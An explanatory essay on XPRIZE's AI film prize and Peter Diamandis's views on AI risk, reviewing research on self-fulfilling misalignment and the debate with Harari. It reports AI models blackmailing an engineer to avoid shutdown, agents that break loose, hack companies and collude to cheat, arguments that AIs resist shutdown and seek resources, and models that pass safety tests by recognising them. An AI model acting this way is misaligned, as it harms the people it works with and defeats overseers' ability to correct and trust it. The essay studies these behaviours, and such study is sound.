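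The grand prize went to *The Gifted*, by a filmmaker who uses the name Jeff Synthesized. It is about an 11-year-old boy who recreates his dead mother's voice and character in code. Something then emerges across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community", according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement.

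Diamandis ruled out films that AI had both written and made "without a human in the loop", and he wanted someone with a passionate vision to drive the work. His wording was narrower than Fortune's report that the films had to be human and not AI-driven, which seems to conflict with Mega's description of the project as "AI-made". Jeff Synthesized developed the project alone, from a personal story, so it meets Diamandis's rule even if software produced every frame. The rule is vague about how much a person must do, since someone who types one sentence into a video generator is also in the loop. It suits both Google, which sells an AI filmmaking tool called Flow, and the Six Ds, because one person can now make a trailer that used to need a crew.

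The film's plot is an odd way to promote safe AI, because a system that spreads through a town's networks and acts quietly on its own judgement is close to what safety researchers want to prevent. All goes well in the film because the system is kind, but the hard part of AI safety is making sure that a system is kind.

### Whether AI learns villainy from fiction

Diamandis's argument in Fortune was about human audiences, but supporters of hopeful science fiction can also argue that better stories might produce better AI. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, and much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive or attack humans. The argument relies on the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that AI models act badly partly because their training text is full of AIs that act badly.

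The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

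The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem arose because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. According to this explanation, when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the training had attached good behaviour to the name.

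The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, about 12,000 stories with calm, psychologically healthy characters reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 beyond what the documents had achieved.

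Another method was more efficient. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives careful advice to a *user* facing a moral dilemma lowered it to about 1 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 65 percent figure, which came from a different test, but explaining the reasons for good behaviour clearly mattered more than showing the behaviour.

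These experiments show that stories can improve a model. They are weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, because Anthropic did not train a Claude without fictional villains to see whether it would still resort to blackmail. The scenario has the plot of a thriller, and a model could have learned how to respond from stories about desperate human employees. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in public. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reported that the company mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

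Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't know which features a story needs to work, or whether the method will keep working as models become more capable. They don't think the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. A score of zero applies only to the situations they tested.

### What happens when researchers control the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the cause. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model then answered thousands of questions about an AI in a difficult position, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals.

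| Training text | Misaligned answers, scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned answers, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, which supports the hypothesis. But adding good examples helped far more, and extra bad examples did little harm outside the scenarios they described. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with extra bad examples gave misaligned answers only 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The bad examples did lasting damage only when the researchers added them near the end of the initial training, which left the finished assistant giving misaligned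 answers about 43 percent of the time. A model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, so a world without dystopian fiction would not necessarily produce safer AI.

The successful documents were often dense texts about an AI weighing a dangerous choice and rejecting it, with thousands of documents for each scenario, and most were nothing like films. Tice and colleagues also produced 881 million tokens of long stories by adding friendly AIs to out-of-copyright fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These stories did much worse than the dense documents. One likely reason is that most of a story is plot and scenery. The stories were also less similar to the test questions, so the comparison doesn't show that fiction itself was the problem.

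A related project produced 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about angelic beings who always help humanity. The plan was to train a model on them, then tell it that it was one of these beings. This worked to some extent, but blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. The project's progress report, *Special Persona Training*, ends "a bit more pessimistic" about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI its character.

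The results from a larger model are more discouraging. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, and another on as many of the bad ones. A third copy received neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training. They still differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

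Blackmail was an exception, where the copy trained on good examples did better, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on a broader test of concern for human welfare. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. These were early experiments on one model and one kind of document, so they don't contradict Anthropic's results, which came from richer stories and from documents about a particular character. Training text about AI affects how models behave, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of text, when it is used in training and what training follows.

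### A few films against a training corpus

The film prize would add very little to the text that language models are trained on. A three-minute trailer has room for perhaps 450 spoken words, or 600 tokens, so the dialogue of all 2,500 entries would come to about 1.5 million tokens. When Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI and hostile non-human minds out of their 500-billion-token corpus, they removed 9.3 percent of it, or roughly 46 billion tokens. Their filter was broad, but the trailers would still add only one token for every 31,000 it removed.

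A feature film makes little difference to this. A screenplay is around 30,000 tokens, so Anthropic's set of 14 million tokens was the length of about 470 screenplays. At $25 per million tokens, a model could write that much for $350, before the cost of checking it. XPRIZE's winner gets $2.5 million for one film. The film's writer also has to please an audience, while a laboratory can order stories about exactly the choices it worries about.

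A famous film also reaches a training corpus through the writing it inspires. People have written reviews, essays, jokes and imitations of *The Terminator* for four decades, and these must contain far more words than its script. *The Gifted* could have a similar effect if it became a classic, but few films do, and it would take years. The prize is therefore a very inefficient way to improve AI models. The case for it rests on what the films do for people, as Diamandis argued in Fortune.

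### No prize for safety

None of XPRIZE's 30 competitions appears to have had AI safety or alignment as its goal. The Watson contest came closest, because its judges considered ethics and safety, but the teams had built their products for other purposes.

XPRIZE was due to choose new prizes at a meeting in October 2026. By December 1, it had added two contests, Interspecies Communication and Race to End Suicide, to the fundraising list on its website and moved a learning prize from that list to its active contests. The lists give only names, so it is unclear whether these changes came out of the October meeting. Neither list included a prize for AI safety.

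The prize format may be part of the reason. A team can prove that AI can help control malaria by doing it once in front of judges. One good performance can't prove that an AI system is safe, because the system might still fail in situations that nobody tested. But some safety work does suit a prize. Organisers could train a hidden flaw into a model and pay the first team to find it, and checking the result would be nearly as easy as checking whether a spacecraft reached an altitude of 100 kilometres. Anthropic has run such an exercise among its own researchers.

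## Diamandis and the case that advanced AI is dangerous

Diamandis called AI "a massive opportunity for humanity, not a threat" in a 2015 article, before he complained to TED about the "dystopian conversation". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, arguing that an AI far more capable than people could end human control of the future. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that the book packaged arguments Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been making for years, and that it briefly alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

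In the first half of 2026 Diamandis still treated fear as the main problem. In April he warned Altucher of a "pandemic of fear". In June, on the *Into the Impossible* podcast episode *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* (2026), the host asked him about Adam Becker, a physicist and journalist who wrote a book against Silicon Valley's visions of the future. "What a loser," Diamandis said, and pointed to the charts of falling child mortality in his own book. The same month he complained about who decides which AI models people may use. By August he accepted that the distrustful public "is not wrong", but he endorsed visible results as the remedy, "not safety pledges".

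In *We've Seen This Before… Many Times*, published on November 9, Diamandis (2026) scored technological upheavals in American history for job disruption, backlash, fear, and speed and breadth. AI and robotics ranked seventh. Three weeks later he published *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, subtitled "The 18 Months That Decide the Century". The two newsletters conflict less than they seem to, because his scores left out the chance that people lose control of a technology, which was the subject of the later one. He wrote the second newsletter after watching The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI.

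### Why superintelligence might be dangerous by default

Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. He also argues that almost any goal gives a system reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist being shut down, even if it has no hatred of people.

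The first part is a problem for what Diamandis said in June, when he predicted that AI would produce wisdom by simulating up to a hundred billion scenarios and reporting which one "has the best outcome". Simulation can predict what each choice leads to, but picking the best outcome also requires a standard for judging them. A system with bad goals could run the same simulations and choose differently.

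Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. With anything like today's methods, they write, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They think governments can still prevent it with sufficiently aggressive policy.

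Most of the dispute is about the step to wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked on that text, defend the step in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection rewarded ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, and this produced a liking for sweetness and sex. That liking led people to eat energy-rich food and have children until they had other options, such as calorie-free soda and contraception. Training also rewards behaviour, and developers cannot yet choose or reliably read the drives behind it. A capable AI with the wrong drives would have good reason to behave well while people were still testing it.

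A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) pointed to that summer's events in an anniversary post with the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May, and in July they were hacking other companies. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. This is good evidence for Bostrom's second point, since the agents sought resources nobody had told them to seek. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because an agent that cheats on its task may be aiming only for a good score.

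Current models also give some grounds for hope. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls most language models "pretty well aligned". He says that if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want. He is still very worried about future models.

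### The argument about fear

Diamandis argues in his newsletter that fear is the wrong state in which to make decisions about AI, but he doesn't answer this case directly. He cites Amy Arnsten, a neuroscientist at Yale, who has shown that stress chemicals weaken the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and solve complex problems, and strengthen the more primitive responses of the amygdala. Frightened people, he reasons, think about the next few minutes. He adds that motorcyclists steer toward whatever they stare at, and that "civilizations work the same way".

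Arnsten's finding is about acute stress in one person's brain. A legislator who has worried about AI for three years has not been in fight or flight all that time, and governments sometimes plan well because they are afraid. Fear of skin cancer helped produce the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Diamandis also doesn't explain how a whole society would steer toward what it stares at, as in the motorcycle analogy. The closest thing to such a mechanism is self-fulfilling misalignment, and experiments on it gave mixed results.

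Diamandis's own proposals also require close attention to bad outcomes. He wants competing laboratories to search one another's models for flaws, and the people doing that work would have to spend their time imagining how the models could fail.

He has a better point if he means fatalism, since people who are sure of disaster have no reason to try to prevent it. Harari agrees. In August he told The Economist that company leaders often call the loss of human control inevitable, and that doing so relieves them of responsibility, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026).

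### The exchange with Harari

Harari argues that AI is an agent rather than a tool. At Davos in January 2026, he compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (dig.watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He also told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost the country to them. Diamandis's charts of child mortality don't answer this objection, because they record what people did with tools.

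By October he was blunter. He said in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) that there is no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that "chickens don't control humans". He doesn't want to stop AI, but he wants people to use existing systems in medicine and transport rather than race to superintelligence.

Diamandis objects to three of Harari's claims. The first is that the laboratories are betting "we will create gods and they will be our slaves". Diamandis calls this a false choice, because a superintelligence could have interests of its own and still support humanity's. He borrows an analogy from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks: a mother is far more intelligent than her infant and wants only the best for it.

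The analogy is a fair answer to the line about chickens, since a crying baby does control its mother to some extent. But Hinton offered it in 2025 as something developers should try to build, and said he did not know how. Evolution gave mothers their instincts because mothers without them left fewer descendants, and nothing similar ties an AI to people. Hinton's own estimates of the risk are also high. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the existential risk at more than 50 percent. The analogy also fits badly with Diamandis's demand that humanity write the AI's objectives, since infants do not write their mothers' objectives.

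Harari also claims that abundance will come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis replies that an AI that wants energy and computing power has "every reason to help us build fusion", along with solar power in space and asteroid mining. He argues that those breakthroughs would also make food, water and health care cheaper, so the two kinds of abundance "can compound together".

They can, but the argument leaves out a step. An AI that wants energy has a reason to build fusion plants. It doesn't follow that it has a reason to share the power. Suppose AI multiplies the world's energy supply by *k* and people keep a share *s* of the total. If people use all of it today, they will have *s* × *k* times as much as before, so they gain only if *s* is greater than 1/*k*:

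| Energy supply | Share people keep | Energy for people, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 50% | 5 times as much |
| 10 times today's | 10% | The same |
| 10 times today's | 5% | Half as much |
| 100 times today's | 5% | 5 times as much |

The last row supports Diamandis's case. As the total grows, people need a smaller share of it, and a superintelligence that cared about them even slightly might leave them rich. But their share could also be zero. America uses far more energy than it did in 1915, but most of its working horses disappeared after cars and tractors took over their work, because horses had no say in how the country used the energy. The outcome for people depends on who controls the energy, or on the AI's goals if people don't control it.

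InternetUA reports that Musk expects AI to far surpass humans and create enormous abundance within ten years, but thinks people are unlikely to stay in control. Harari agreed with two of the three forecasts, about intelligence and control, if current trends continue. Diamandis partly accepts the concern about control when he writes that the real issue is "authorship", meaning that people must decide what AI is for.

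In his third reply, Diamandis answers "Maybe" to Harari's claim that people are unlikely to control a superintelligence for long. He writes that control alone "was never the goal" and that developers should maximise alignment "ahead of everything else". In 2015 he had called AI no threat, but he now accepts that people may be unable to overrule it and would then have to rely on alignment.

Paul Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training language models to do what people want, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI will find the solution while it is rapidly improving itself. Christiano also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The researchers Daniel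 Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed in a discussion about how well such systems would treat people, and about how much we can infer from the good manners of today's models (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Diamandis's optimism depends on such systems treating people well, and his three replies do little to show that they would.

### What he asks the laboratories to do

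The first step Diamandis proposes is for every laboratory to publish its AI's objective. The objective he suggests is abundance for every person on Earth. Publishing an objective lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its makers' intentions, and Anthropic already publishes a constitution for Claude. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the hard part is getting the model to adopt the written goal.

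The wording of Diamandis's objective also matters. IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари* reports Harari's fear that people could end up in a position like livestock's. A well-kept cow has food, water, warmth and a vet, which is most of what the objective asks for. Diamandis adds that people should be free to find and pursue a purpose, but the short version he puts in bold leaves this out.

The second step is to pace the frontier. Diamandis agrees with Harari that the problem is pace. He wants a shared measure of progress and endorses a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made on November 22. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct token a probability *p*, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*. A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance scores ln 8, or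 about 2.08, and better models score lower. Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on log-perplexity limits and promise not to cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

A shared number would be useful, but only if everyone tests on the same text and counts in the same units, because laboratories split text into tokens differently. It also covers only the first stage of training. Models gain much of their skill as agents afterwards, so a company could respect the limit while its agents became far more capable.

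Diamandis also likes Musk's idea that rival laboratories should test every frontier model before its release. He argues that competitors are highly motivated to find each other's flaws. But they also have reasons to delay each other, or to be lenient with a company that will soon test their own model. A check before release also comes late if the danger is an AI that already does research inside the company.

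His third step is for laboratories to disclose every quarter how much of their computing power goes to alignment. He recalls that OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023. Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team that was to use it, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Quarterly figures would have shown the shortage early.

Diamandis also wants an independent alignment benchmark that scores every frontier model. Only partial versions exist, such as the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which grades companies rather than models. In summer 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and DeepSeek an F. Diamandis wants laboratories to compete on alignment as fiercely as they do on coding. But alignment is harder to test than coding, because a misaligned model can pass by recognising the test and behaving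 well until it is over.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report illustrates how little anyone can measure so far. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, which is a strong argument for Diamandis's second step.

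### How much time pacing buys

Diamandis published his newsletter on November 30, the same day Dario Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Goertzel reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly co-signed the call, and that the White House pushed back. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) now proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI.

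Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled what such measures achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

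| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| The same with a wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The pause gains only three days, about half a percent of Diamandis's 18 months, because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods gain more time in this model because they slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The 14-day figure assumes that Anthropic keeps up the wait throughout, though the company has adopted it only as an experiment.

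So people who agree on "pace" have very different plans. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It wants to pause AI research immediately and then try to reach a deal with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People also die when cures are delayed, and Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Diamandis agrees with Amodei and wants to pace progress rather than "slam on the brakes", but he doesn't say for how long.

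### Broad access or tight limits

Diamandis's June complaint is hard to reconcile with his November steps. If rivals test every model before release, somebody has to decide what happens when a model fails, and that person decides which models people may use.

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, makes a fuller case for broad access. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that the defenders of critical infrastructure also need capable AI. Amodei's worries include terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Having a hundred suppliers prevents any single company from dominating, but it also raises the risk of a biological attack, because someone who wants to make a virus needs only the least careful supplier.

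Existing models could already deliver some of what Diamandis promises, such as free tutoring, and Harari recommends using them in much this way. Fusion power and new cures may well need stronger models, and for those goals the choice between speed and safety is harder to avoid.

### A third position

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan do not accept Diamandis's timetable or the view that extinction is the default outcome. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable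 answers and on open-ended ones.

They prioritise institutional reform and what they call societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal with a chatbot or an AI acting on its own. Such resilience would help much less against a superintelligence like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so how much to rely on it depends on whether such a system is coming soon.
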